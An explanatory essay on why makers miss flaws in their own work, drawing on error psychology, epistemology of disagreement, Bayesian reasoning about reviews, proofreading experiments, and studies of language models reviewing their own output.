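# The creator's blind spot: why makers miss the flaws in their own unfinished work

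## What self-review is and what the claim about it says

Self-review means checking one's own work. Authors reread their drafts, programmers look over their code before they submit it, and users often ask a language model to check the answer it has just given. An old complaint is that self-review misses flaws another reader would catch.

Suppose a writer has drafted the annual report of a town's bus service. According to the summary on the first page, ridership rose in every quarter, but the table on page six lists 219,000 trips for the second quarter and 204,000 for the third. The writer rereads the whole draft twice, fixes a few commas and sees nothing else wrong. A colleague finds the contradiction within a minute. It is easy to spot because both numbers are in the table, and the writer can read a table as well as most people.

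The writer here is the maker, the person or system that produced the work under review. The production context is what the maker carries over from making the work: intentions, reasons, rejected options, earlier drafts and, if the maker is a language model, the conversation so far. A review in a fresh context starts without any of this, even if the reviewer is the same person or model. An outside reviewer is a different person or model from the maker. The colleague is an outside reviewer with a fresh context, but an outside reviewer can also have a good deal of production context, like a spouse who has heard about the bus report every evening for a month. An external check is a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the work, such as a script that compares every figure in the summary with the table.

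### Knowledge, ability and stake

The phrase "fresh eyes" combines several differences between the writer and the colleague. The writer knows how the draft came about and what each sentence was supposed to mean. The two can also differ in ability, and if the writer tends to skip tables, distance from the draft won't fix that. The writer also has a stake in the review, because the report carries the writer's name and finding a flaw means another evening's work.

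Accountants have long treated self-review as a separate problem from self-interest. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) describes a "self-interest threat", where a financial or other interest sways an accountant's judgement, and a "self-review threat", where an accountant fails to evaluate properly an earlier judgement on which the present work relies. An accountant with no financial stake in the outcome can still face the self-review threat. The definition also covers earlier work by anyone else in the same firm, so having a colleague do the review does not automatically remove the threat.

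The separation matters because the usual remedies act on different things. A fresh context removes only the production context. A writer who forgot the draft completely and reread it as a stranger's would be just as skilled with tables as before, and would still want to be finished on learning whose report it was. A different reviewer may change all three at once. That makes an outside reviewer the stronger remedy in principle, but it also makes the colleague's success hard to interpret, since the story doesn't show which difference was responsible. Some of the changes may also make the review worse, for example if the colleague is less skilled with tables or has a motive to find fault, such as wanting the writer's job.

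Some of the production context is useful to a reviewer. A reviewer who has never seen the request, for example, cannot judge whether the work answers it. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), a study of language models that review each other's work, raises this problem with an earlier experiment. The fresh reviewer in that experiment saw neither the conversation nor the original request, so the comparison could not separate the effects of losing each.

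### Context windows, turns and sessions

A person has to wait for the production context to fade, but with a language model, one can leave it out. The model's weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and determine how it continues a text, are the same in every conversation. Whatever is particular to one conversation has to be in the context window, which Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The newest Claude models have room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps no other record of the conversation, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that each request is independent, so the earlier messages have to be sent again with each new one. A user's message and the model's response make up a turn, and a session is a run of turns that starts with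 the same weights as any other session but none of the earlier conversation.

If a model had drafted the bus report and were asked to check it in the same session, its context window would still contain every instruction and every discarded version. On recent Claude models, the window also keeps the reasoning the model generated while drafting, by default. A new session that received only the finished file would have none of this.

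In practice the separation can be incomplete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which describes the company's coding agent, confirms that each new session starts without the history of previous ones. But the program also loads a file of standing instructions and the opening part of a file of notes the model saved from earlier work. If those notes contain the reason for the sentence about ridership, the new session has some production context.

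### Slips, mistakes and missing parts

Whether the writer could have caught the contradiction by rereading depends partly on how it got there. The writer may have known about the bad third quarter, meant to type "in every quarter but one", and dropped the last two words. Or the writer may have read the revenue column by mistake, believed that ridership rose all year, and meant to type "in every quarter".

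Psychologists call the dropped words a slip because the work departs from the intention. The misread column led to a mistake, where the work matches the intention but the intention is wrong. Reason gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. One who adjusts a kidney patient's dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, even if the prescription is written as intended.

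This difference matters for self-review because makers most naturally check their work by comparing it with what they meant. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 recorded incidents and argued that people detect a slip only when some monitoring process registers a discrepancy between intention and act. Norman left faulty planning out of the study, but added that this kind of monitoring cannot detect an error in the intention itself. The writer who misread the column compares the sentence with the belief behind it and finds that they match. The writer could find the error only by going back to the table, and has no particular reason to do so.

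Slips also get through when people monitor what they do at the wrong level. One driver in Norman's collection wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window" instead. The puzzled passenger asked several times what to do, and each time the driver repeated the request for the window. Norman attributes this to the driver checking whether the word came out properly, not whether it was the right word. A writer who rereads for commas can miss other errors in much the same way.

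Some field evidence suggests that makers catch their slips more reliably than their other errors. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, sorted aviation incident reports by type of error. Most of the errors were mistakes or lapses (required steps that the pilot left out), and in most of these cases air traffic control had to intervene. Few were slips. Alexander infers that pilots catch their own slips before anything worth reporting happens. That is plausible, but there may also be few reported slips because pilots make fewer of them or don't report the harmless ones.

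The bus report has another flaw, an omission rather than a contradiction. Ridership fell in the third quarter because a bridge closure took two routes off the road, but the draft never mentions the closure. When the writer reads the figure 204,000, they think of the bridge and read on without noticing that the explanation is missing.

Unfinished work is full of gaps like this. In *Revising Writer-Based Prose*, Flower describes drafts in which writers write as if talking to themselves, in an elliptical style and with ideas in the order they occurred. Flower regards this as a normal and often efficient way to begin, for experienced adults as much as for students, but inadequate for a reader. Makers mentally fill the gaps in a draft from their plan for it. The plan also gives them an advantage, since only they know whether a missing paragraph is an oversight or is still to be written, and a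 colleague's list of gaps will include several that the writer already meant to fill.

An outside reader may also overlook missing parts, since they can't be seen on the page as a wrong number can. Norman observed that when someone forgets both an action and the intention to perform it, little remains to alert the person or an onlooker. The colleague asks about the third quarter only because a figure in the table looks odd.

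An experiment with a language model fits this. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. The model found far more of the factual errors than the errors of omission, whether or not it reviewed in the session that held the production history. It found 50% of the factual errors and 20% of the omissions in that session, and 48% and 19% in a fresh one.

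### Counting what a review finds

Suppose the bus report has five real flaws, and the writer's self-review lists four, but only two of those are real. The other two are false alarms. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the review reports, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The miss rate is the share of real flaws that the review misses, here 3 of 5, or 60%.

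Precision and recall come from the study of search engines. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), in *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, explain that one needs both because anyone can reach perfect recall by returning everything. If the draft has 200 sentences and each of the five flaws is in a different one, a reviewer who marks every sentence as faulty misses nothing but has a precision of 2.5%. Accuracy, the share of sentences judged correctly, is no better a measure, because a reviewer who passes all 200 sentences without reading them is right about 195, or 97.5%.

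The usual way to combine precision (P) and recall (R) in one number is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the writer, this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart. The reviewer who marked every sentence would have an ordinary average of just over 51%, but an F1 of about 5%.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a case where a missed flaw does far more harm than a wasted query. It also counts a misplaced comma the same as a false statement about ridership. Precision deserves separate attention when the reviewer has been told to look for flaws. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of its coding agent, warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work. So the colleague's review isn't necessarily better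 than the writer's just because its list is longer.

### How much the claim says

People who say that makers are blind to flaws in their own work may mean different things, and evidence for one version of the claim often doesn't support another.

Taken literally, the claim is that makers find no flaws, or none that matter. A popular handbook entry, Universal Principles of Design's *Creator Blindness*, comes close to this. It defines the condition as a creator's inability to see fundamental flaws in their creation, and allows that designers do dwell on cosmetic ones. As a general statement this is false. People in Norman's collection caught many of their own slips, often in the middle of the act. In Song's experiment a single review in the original session found about 28% of the planted errors, and 32% of those that Song had graded as critical, so the catches were not all cosmetic. (The errors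 were planted, which means that the model was finding flaws in its own work that it had not itself introduced. Norman's cases don't have that weakness.)

A more careful version of the claim is that makers find fewer flaws than others would. Testing it requires comparing the maker's miss rate with a second reviewer's on the same work. Song's figures show why. The same-session review missed about 72% of the errors, a high rate, but the fresh-session review missed about 73%. The fresh session had a slightly higher F1, 28.6% against 27.1%, a difference chance could easily produce (p = 0.26). The claim must also specify who the others are. The writer after a month's holiday, a colleague from the same office and a professional auditor are three different comparisons, and the writer might do worse than the auditor but as well as the colleague.

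The most modest version of the claim is that a maker's clean verdict on their own work should not settle the matter. One can accept this without thinking makers are worse at reviewing than other people. ICAEW, for example, requires accountants to assess the self-review threat and, if it is too great, to remove its cause, apply a safeguard or decline the job. It does not presume that they misjudge their own earlier work. Anthropic's guide likewise recommends having a fresh model try to refute a result, "so the agent doing the work isn't the one grading it", though this is practical advice to users, not an experimental finding.

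However, even the modest version of the claim needs an argument. A reviewer who misses three flaws in five gives weak assurance when they report finding none, whether they are the writer or a colleague. Singling out the writer requires a further reason. The obvious candidate is that the writer checks the sentence about ridership against the same belief that produced it.

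## The epistemic argument: why a maker's own check is weak evidence

The case for singling out the maker is an argument about evidence, and it has four steps:

1. A flaw survives into the draft because something made it look right to the maker.
2. In a self-review, the maker consults many of the same beliefs and reasons as before.
3. The flaw therefore tends to look right again.
4. A clean verdict from the maker therefore adds little to what the draft already showed, which is that the maker thought it was right.

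The misread column in the bus report fits all four. The same misreading led the writer to write the sentence about ridership and later to approve it. Other flaws fit less well, so the strength of the argument depends on what share of flaws are like this one.

### How a flaw comes to look right

The first step of the argument doesn't apply to slips. A writer who accidentally dropped the words "but one" never believed the sentence on the page, so comparing it with their beliefs should expose the error. If they still miss it, the cause must be how people read, which this argument doesn't explain. The first step also doesn't apply to gaps that the maker has knowingly left for later. The missing bridge closure is an intermediate case, because the writer never judged that the report could do without it, yet the page looked complete.

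Makers have trouble seeing their own mistakes partly for a logical reason. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that "One can mistrust one's own senses, but not one's own belief." He adds that if a verb meant "to believe falsely", nobody could sensibly use it in the first person present. A colleague can say that a writer falsely believes ridership rose, and next week the writer can say "I falsely believed it". But the writer can't sincerely say "I falsely believe it" today, because anyone who sees that a belief is false has already begun to give it up.

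A forum post titled *Wittgenstein was wrong* objects that people often fail to disavow a belief fully when they first recognise it as false. That is a fair point about psychology, and a maker may well leave a sentence in place after starting to doubt it. But that maker has a doubt to act on, while the writer of the bus report has none.

Wittgenstein was discussing G. E. Moore's puzzle that "It is raining but I do not believe it" may well be true of someone, yet is absurd for that person to say. Sorensen (1988), in *Blindspots*, treats Moore's sentence as one of a large family of consistent propositions that certain people cannot rationally accept, even though they might be true. Dodd (2017), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, restates the version for knowledge, in which a proposition is an epistemic blindspot for a person at a given time if it is consistent but that person cannot know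 it then.

In the case of the bus report, one example is the sentence "Ridership fell in the third quarter, and the writer does not believe that it fell." This is true, and the colleague can know it, but the writer can't, because knowing it would require believing the first half, which would make the second half false.

The writer can still find the flaw, because the blindspot is the whole sentence, including the part about the writer's belief. "Ridership fell in the third quarter" is an ordinary fact that the writer can learn by turning to page six. Once they do, they no longer hold the false belief. Sorensen's idea implies only that makers can't have a correct list of their own current false beliefs.

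Makers can know that the list is not empty. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes an author whose book makes many statements, s₁ to sₙ. The author believes every one of them. But the author has written books before, and readers and reviewers found errors in those, so the author also has good grounds to believe that at least one statement in the new book is false:

not (s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ)

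Each of these beliefs seems rational, yet they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief may be rational while the set of them is not. He admits a consequence that may be unwelcome: an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them but has no idea which.

The paradox looks milder if one thinks in degrees of confidence. Suppose the bus report has 200 sentences, the writer is 99% sure of each, and errors in different sentences are independent. The chance that all 200 are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The writer should then be about 87% sure that the report contains an error, and still 99% sure of each sentence. The writer could reread all 200 sentences, find nothing wrong with any of them, and remain just as worried about the report as a whole. It also matters that Makinson's author learned of the earlier errors, the source of the worry, from other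 people's corrections.

### Consulting the same source twice

In another passage of the *Philosophical Investigations*, someone unsure of a train's departure time checks it by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein replies that this confirms nothing unless the remembered page can itself be tested. He compares such a check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. "Justification consists in appealing to something independent", he writes. He was discussing whether a table that exists only in the imagination can justify the use of a word, but the remark applies just as well to a writer who reviews a sentence by checking it against memory.

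The newspaper comparison also shows where the argument stops applying. A second copy can't show that a story is false, but it would expose a smudged digit in the first copy. Likewise, going through the same work again can catch a one-time error, but not an error in the source.

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, makes a similar point with a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out their share, including a 20% tip and rounded up to the nearest dollar. One of them gets $43. Reflecting on having got $43 should not make that person more confident. Learning that the friend also got $43 should, and learning that the friend got $45 should make the person less confident. Christensen concludes that people can use someone else's reaction to the evidence, but not their own, to check whether they have read the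 evidence correctly.

Feeling clear about the answer doesn't help either. Christensen imagines a volunteer in the trial of a drug that impairs algebraic reasoning without the person noticing. The volunteer watches tapes of earlier sessions in which they insisted, even heatedly, on plainly wrong answers. If they are then given a pill that has a 50% chance of being the drug, they should trust their algebra much less than usual, however lucid they feel. Everyone else working on the same problem can ignore the pill. If a fault would leave the sense of clarity intact, that sense is no evidence that the fault is absent. The writer who misread the column is in the same position, because they reread their false sentence with as much confidence as a true one.

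However, remembering an answer is different from working it out again. A person who forgot to carry a digit will probably carry it the next time and get a different result. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean either a token, the particular episode of thinking that took place, or a type, a pattern of thinking that someone could repeat. A recalculation is a new token of the same type. It has a real chance of exposing a slip in the first calculation, but if the pattern itself is faulty, say because the diner took the tip to be 15%, it will give the same wrong share every time.

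A maker's review can differ from their first judgment for two reasons. They may redo a step that went wrong by accident and get it right, or they may check the work against something they didn't use to make it, such as the table on page six, a rough estimate or a calculator. A writer who opens page six and reads the column headings is still reviewing their own work, but is no longer checking it against the belief that produced it. The argument is strongest when makers review in the way that comes most naturally, by reading the draft through and asking whether it seems right.

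### Vouching for one's own judgment

The writer would be arguing in a circle if they defended their own checks by citing years of good reports, but knew the reports were good only from those checks. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines this kind of circularity closely.

Alston's example is sense perception. The simplest way to show that it is reliable is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. Suppose one of them was that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check it, somebody had to look. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because the reliability of perception isn't one of its premises, but anyone who accepts those premises is already relying on it in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

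Alston is fairly tolerant of epistemic circularity. He thinks a person can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of them without first having justified a belief that perception is reliable. The premises of an epistemically circular argument can therefore be justified and can support its conclusion, but the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source. A later article, *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that even this tolerant position has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

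The limit that Alston concedes is the important part for self-review, because people ask for a review when they don't yet trust the maker's judgment of the work. A record of the maker's own verdicts can't remove that doubt, even if every verdict was correct.

Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability must use premises drawn from that same source. Perception is plausibly basic, but a writer's ability to find errors is not, because a colleague can test it by planting ten errors in an old report and counting how many the writer finds, much as Song did with a language model. The circularity is a good reason not to let makers certify their own reviewing, but a test like this can still show how good that reviewing is.

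### Answering an objection

The same circular reasoning can appear when somebody else finds the flaw. For example, a colleague points out that ridership fell in the third quarter, and the writer replies, "It rose in every quarter, so you must have misread the table." The writer is treating the disputed claim as evidence that the colleague made a mistake.

Christensen proposes a principle called Independence to exclude this move. When I decide how much someone's disagreement should count, I should assess their credentials "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". The writer may take into account that the colleague was tired or is careless with tables, but not that the colleague got the answer wrong, since that is the point at issue. At the restaurant, neither friend has any independent reason to think the other less reliable, so the one who got $43 should not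 be much more confident in $43 than in $45.

Elga (2006) defends a closely related rule, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement*. If you count someone as a peer, meaning as good as you are at evaluating such claims, you should give their conclusion the same weight as your own. Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* quotes a formulation on which your probability of being right should equal the one you would have assigned before thinking the disputed issue through. Elga argues that rejecting the view has the absurd result that you could come to regard yourself as better than an advisor just by noting where you disagreed and assuming the advisor made most of the mistakes. A writer who dismissed every query this way would seem to have an excellent record even if many of the queries were right.

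Kelly, the best-known critic of equal weight, thinks that it discards evidence. His *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* defends an alternative, the Total Evidence View. In his objection, as Christensen presents it, two peers called Right and Wrong share evidence that supports a confidence of 0.2 in some claim. Right arrives at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. Equal weight requires both to move to 0.5, as though it made no difference that Right had read the evidence correctly. In a companion case, two peers start at 0.7 and 0.9, and equal weight requires them to settle on 0.8. That is far from what the evidence supports, and Kelly doubts that rational belief is so easy to achieve.

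Christensen agrees that the two at 0.8 are not rational, and that Right and Wrong are not on a par. He replies that a rule about disagreement covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, so following it doesn't make the resulting belief rational in every other respect. Wrong misjudged the original evidence, and moving to 0.5 neither excuses that mistake nor removes the need to correct it. Right is not at fault for responding properly to evidence that happened to be misleading.

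The reply seems adequate, and the objection matters much less in a review anyway. Kelly's peers can compare only their finished judgments, whereas the writer and the colleague can check the table and have no reason to publish a compromise between "rose" and "fell". The colleague's query only needs to get the writer to recheck page six.

Another objection starts from cases where it seems wrong to become much less confident when someone disagrees. Suppose a diner works out the bill on paper, checks it several times, repeats it on a well-tested calculator and gets $43 every time. A friend who seems to have been just as careful announces $45. Many people feel that the diner may stay almost as confident as before and may suspect that something is wrong with the friend. But the diner's only reason for suspicion seems to be that $45 is the wrong answer. Lackey concludes from cases like this that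 Christensen should give up an earlier version of Independence.

Christensen answers that the diner has a different reason. Two people who both use such a reliable method, attentively and sincerely, will almost never disagree, so something odd has happened. One of them may be joking, drunk or only going through the motions. The diner can rule out most of these possibilities for themselves but not for the friend. This reasoning doesn't depend on the figure of $43, and the diner could have set it out before seeing the bill. It fails for sums done once in the head, because the most likely explanation is then an ordinary slip, which people can't rule out by introspection.

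Makers can therefore defend their work against a colleague's objection by appealing to how they checked it, but not to how right it looks. A writer has grounds to suspect that the colleague used an old version of the table if she ran a script over every figure, but not if she only read the draft twice.

The principle remains in dispute. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives a series of counterexamples and endorses a revised version. *More hope for conciliationism*, a later defence of revising one's view in response to disagreement, concedes that philosophers have not settled whether evidence of one's own fallibility should change one's beliefs about the subject at all. Christensen also leaves open exactly how much of one's reasoning to set aside.

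He does argue that we sometimes have to set aside our own reasoning, even when nobody disagrees with it. Suppose the whole bill is $71.20. With the tip, each share is $42.72, which rounds up to $43, and human fallibility doesn't change that. Someone who relied fully on the arithmetic would therefore have no reason to doubt the answer, although everyone knows that people often make mistakes when they calculate in their heads. To take those mistakes into account, they have to stop relying on the calculation for a moment and ask how often calculations like it go wrong. Similarly, a maker would estimate the chance of a flaw from the record of similar drafts rather than from how this one reads.

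### What a clean review is worth

Suppose the record shows that 30% of drafts at this stage contain a serious flaw, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Write p for the chance of a flaw before the review and m for the miss rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean review is

P(flaw | clean) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are flawed. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flawed drafts stops 24 and passes the other 6 along with the 70 sound ones, so 6 of the 76 drafts that pass, or 7.9%, are flawed. A reviewer who catches only 20% stops 6 and passes 24, so 24 of the 94 that pass, or 25.5%, are flawed. The strong reviewer's approval cuts the risk that a draft is flawed by almost three quarters, while the weak reviewer's cuts it by only about 15%.

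The discount applies only when the reviewer reports no flaws. If a weak reviewer reports a flaw, on these assumptions the flaw is certainly there. Makers who find errors in their own work therefore deserve to be believed, and the argument is no reason to skip self-review.

False alarms make a clean verdict worth less still. If the reviewer wrongly objects to a share f of the sound drafts, the formula becomes

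P(flaw | clean) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If the weak reviewer objects to 20% of the sound drafts as well as 20% of the flawed ones, the chance that a draft is flawed when the reviewer doesn't object is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 30%, the same as before the review. The verdict carries no information because this reviewer objects to good and bad drafts equally often.

Neither formula includes who did the review. The maker's verdict is weaker evidence than a stranger's only if the maker misses more flaws or raises more false alarms. The four steps give a reason to expect makers to miss more mistakes, but they don't establish how many more. Song's experiment found miss rates of 72% in the original session and 73% in a fresh one. If we treat these as the chance of missing a single serious flaw, the chance that the flaw is present after a clean review is 23.6% for the original session and 23.8%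 for the fresh one. Both verdicts were weak evidence, and the maker's was no weaker than the fresh session's.

If a second self-review repeats the first exactly, with the same beliefs leading to the same verdict on every sentence, it stops no further drafts and the risk stays at 25.5%. This is like Wittgenstein's example of buying a second copy of a newspaper to check the first. If the second review has the same 20% catch rate but its misses are independent of the first one's, it stops an average of 4.8 of the 24 flawed drafts that passed the first. That leaves 19.2 flawed drafts among the 89.2 that pass both reviews, or 21.5%. Even complete independence lowers the risk by only four percentage points here, because each review catches so few flawed drafts. Seven independent reviews of this kind would leave a risk of 8.2%, still slightly worse than a single review that catches 80%.

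Most second readings by the same maker are neither pure repeats of the first nor fully independent of it, and how independent they are depends largely on the kind of flaw. Suppose that 15 of the 30 flawed drafts contain a slip and 15 contain a mistake, and that each self-review independently catches 80% of the slips but none of the mistakes. The first review stops 12 drafts, so 18 of the remaining 88 are flawed, or 20.5%. The second stops only 2.4 more, which lowers the share to 18.2%. Further rereading can remove the remaining slips, but the 15 drafts with mistakes will remain alongside the 70 sound ones, so the risk never falls below 17.6%.

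## Reading what was meant: proofreading one's own text

The epistemic argument doesn't explain why makers miss their own slips, such as the dropped words "but one" in the bus report. The usual explanation is that they read what they meant instead of what they wrote. The experimental evidence for this is thin, and some results count against it, although most people find it obvious.

### How a wrong word could get past

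The proposed explanation is that the writer remembers the sentence, or at least what it was going to say. On rereading, the opening words bring the rest to mind. Because the writer already expects the next words, they look at fewer of them, and for less time. They fill in whatever they skip from memory, which holds the intended sentence, with "but one" still at the end.

In *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, a dissertation on mistakes in tasks people can do without paying attention, Burgoyne (2019) calls this top-down reading, because knowledge guides it more than print does. Even ordinary reading leaves room for it, because readers don't look directly at every word. Their eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, then jump about eight letters. By one estimate Burgoyne cites, skilled readers skip up to a third of the words in a passage, most often short, common ones.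 In one experiment, readers looked directly at 83% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 38% of function words, such as "of" and "but". When other researchers matched the two kinds of word for length and frequency, readers skipped about 17% of each.

People read a text slightly differently the second time. In an experiment by Hyönä and Niemi, which Burgoyne also describes, people read the same essay twice. The number of fixations (pauses of the eyes on one spot) fell from 9.8 to 9.3 per sentence, and the average fixation shortened from 254 to 243 milliseconds. These drops of 4 to 5% are too small to suggest that people skimmed the essay on the second reading.

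There is better evidence that people miss errors in words they expect. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore containing 40 misspelled words, each with one wrong vowel. Some students read "the solar systim", where "solar" makes "system" easy to predict, and others read "cosmos systim". A word counted as predictable if at least five of ten people could fill it in when shown the sentence with a blank, and as unpredictable if at most one could. The 71 students in the analysis found about 86% of the misspellings in unpredictable words and about 80% of those in predictable ones.

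Two more experiments with different instructions found an effect in the same direction, but the statistical support was uneven. Harris and Perfetti tested whether the effect would hold for other readers and for other words. The test for readers was significant in all three experiments. The test for words was significant in the first, borderline in the second (p = 0.06) and not significant in the third. The effect is probably real, but at six percentage points it is too small to call blindness.

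None of these students had written the biography. Applying the result to makers assumes that people find their own sentences especially predictable, which is plausible. But a writer who remembers the intended sentence can also compare the page with it, which could offset the harm from expecting certain words.

The same students found only 48% of the repeated words ("but but") and 52% of the missing ones. So a reader who has never seen the bus report might well miss a dropped word too, and the writer's failure to notice it doesn't need a special explanation.

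### Familiar text by someone else

Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, found that familiarity with a text helped proofreaders. If familiarity made readers fill in the page from memory, it should have hurt them, whoever wrote the text. As Burgoyne describes the design, some participants read short, clean passages several times and then proofread versions with misspellings such as "ahout" for "about". These participants worked faster and found about 10% more of the errors than people who had never seen the passages. Levy and Begin (1984), in a second article with the same main title, removed a possible confound and got the same result. They attributed the advantage to more efficient processing. On this account, a reader who already understands the passage has more attention for the words.

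Because "ahout" isn't a word, participants might have caught it by scanning for odd strings of letters without really reading. Levy and three colleagues therefore also used wrong words, such as "sale" for "sail" or "major" for "mayor", in *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986). Readers can catch these only by following the sense of the sentence, and familiarity helped with them too.

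Later experiments tested more directly whether readers fill in familiar text from memory. In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead (1992) had people cross out the misspellings in the same text four or five times, with new misspellings each time. Readers got faster with each trial but caught at least as many errors. In *Repeated Readings*, Levy, Nicholls and Kohen (1993) ran a similar experiment with children in grades three to five, who also read faster and found more errors on later readings. Levy and colleagues concluded that this contradicts the theory that readers of a familiar text sample the print and fill in the rest from memory, an idea the popular account of self-review also depends on.

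Harris and Perfetti call the evidence on familiarity contradictory. They cite a 2012 study by Pilotti and Chodorow in which people became less likely to detect errors as a text became more familiar. Pilotti and Chodorow suspected that their results differed from Levy's because their participants had studied whole essays but proofread only isolated sentences.

How people become familiar with a text also seems to affect how well they proofread it. In experiments by Pilotti and colleagues, people who had typed out a passage were then better at noticing misspellings in it, but people who had used the passage to write their own essay were not. Composing may produce a less helpful familiarity than reading or copying does, although this doesn't mean that writers are worse than strangers at proofreading their own text.

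### Students checking their own essays

In 1993 Daneman and Stainton tested how well students proofread their own writing. The students spent 30 minutes writing a short essay about student life, and the experimenters then added errors, such as "student like" for "student life". One group proofread their own essays, another proofread essays they had never seen, and a third proofread other students' essays after reading clean copies three times. All the students knew that errors had been added. Each group had only about ten students.

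Burgoyne reports that students found 20% fewer errors in their own essays than in familiar essays by others. The gap between a writer and a stranger is smaller, because repeated reading helped students with other people's essays, as it did in Levy's experiments. They found 7% more errors in familiar essays than in unfamiliar ones. Burgoyne generally uses "percent" to mean percentage points. If that is the case here, the students' detection rate was about 13 points lower for their own essays than for unfamiliar ones.

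That would still be a large gap if it were reliable, but groups of ten are too small to show that. One careless student who scores 50 points lower than the others at finding errors lowers the group's average by five points.

In a second experiment, students waited two weeks before proofreading, and they then checked their own essays as accurately as familiar essays by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the earlier gap came from extreme familiarity right after writing, not from authorship itself. Familiar essays had been the easiest to check in the first experiment, so after a break, a writer might even do better than someone new to the text. But the groups were small, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists, and the advice to set a draft aside before proofreading has less support than its popularity suggests.

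Pilotti and Chodorow got the opposite result in 2009. A computer program replaced function words with other real words, both in a passage the participant had written and in someone else's. Participants proofread their own passages better. Pilotti and Chodorow attributed this to the way errors the writer didn't make stand out in prose the writer knows well. Their results also suggested that changing the look of the text could weaken the advantage. Writers sometimes switch typefaces to make a draft seem unfamiliar, but on this evidence the switch could make such errors harder to spot.

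### A larger test

Burgoyne repeated the Daneman and Stainton design with more people and an eye tracker. In the first experiment, 64 undergraduates wrote essays, and 20 errors were then planted in each. Students who checked their own essays soon after writing them found 88.6% of the errors, while those who checked someone else's found 83.3%. The difference was about one error per essay and not quite statistically significant (p = .059). The writers also made fewer fixations, as the theory predicts, but they didn't miss more errors. A week later there was no significant difference between the groups.

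Perhaps the students didn't know their essays well enough for the effect to appear. To test this, Burgoyne ran a second experiment with 100 students in four groups of 25. Half of the students studied their essay before proofreading it, whether it was their own or someone else's. The groups found these shares of the planted errors:

| Essay | Not studied first | Studied first |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own | 85.4% | 82.8% |
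| Another student's | 85.6% | 88.8% |

Without extra study, the writers and the strangers were 0.2 points apart. With extra study, the gap was six points in the direction of the popular claim (p = .051). Burgoyne had predicted this pattern, which counts in its favour. But roughly half of the gap arose because study helped people with someone else's essay, so it is a poor estimate of how much writers lose by knowing their own. Both groups had also just studied the text, unlike a colleague who picks up the bus report for the first time.

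In the eye-tracking data, students who had studied their own essays made 707 fixations on average and finished in 163 seconds, while those who had studied someone else's made 857 and took 197 seconds. This gives some support to the theory that the writers were relying on memory, but they may also just have been bored, having written the essay and studied it before proofreading it. Burgoyne did not examine whether students had skipped the errors they missed or had looked straight at them without noticing, so the step in which the eye passes over the wrong word remains untested.

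Burgoyne then pooled the results of both experiments. On average, students were worse at proofreading their own essays by 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Given how much scores varied in the second experiment, this small effect amounts to a little over one percentage point, or one extra missed error in every four essays. Burgoyne calculated that a study would need 4,298 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size. But the interval is wide, so the data don't rule out a moderate disadvantage or advantage for writers.

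Other things clearly mattered more than who wrote the text. Students who did well in the first session of Burgoyne's first experiment tended to do well a week later (a correlation of .37), and those who scored higher on reasoning tests tended to find more errors. A colleague who spots what the writer missed may just be a better proofreader. The reader's purpose also matters. When Harris and Perfetti presented the task as comprehension and only added that they would appreciate it if readers circled any typos, detection fell from 83% to 71%, even excluding readers who circled nothing. A writer who rereads a draft to see whether the argument works probably reads in much the same way.

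The claim that "you can't proofread your own work" is false for typing errors. Even the milder claim that writers are worse than strangers at catching them has little support. It rests mainly on one small experiment, while a larger one found no reliable difference and Pilotti and Chodorow found that writers did better.

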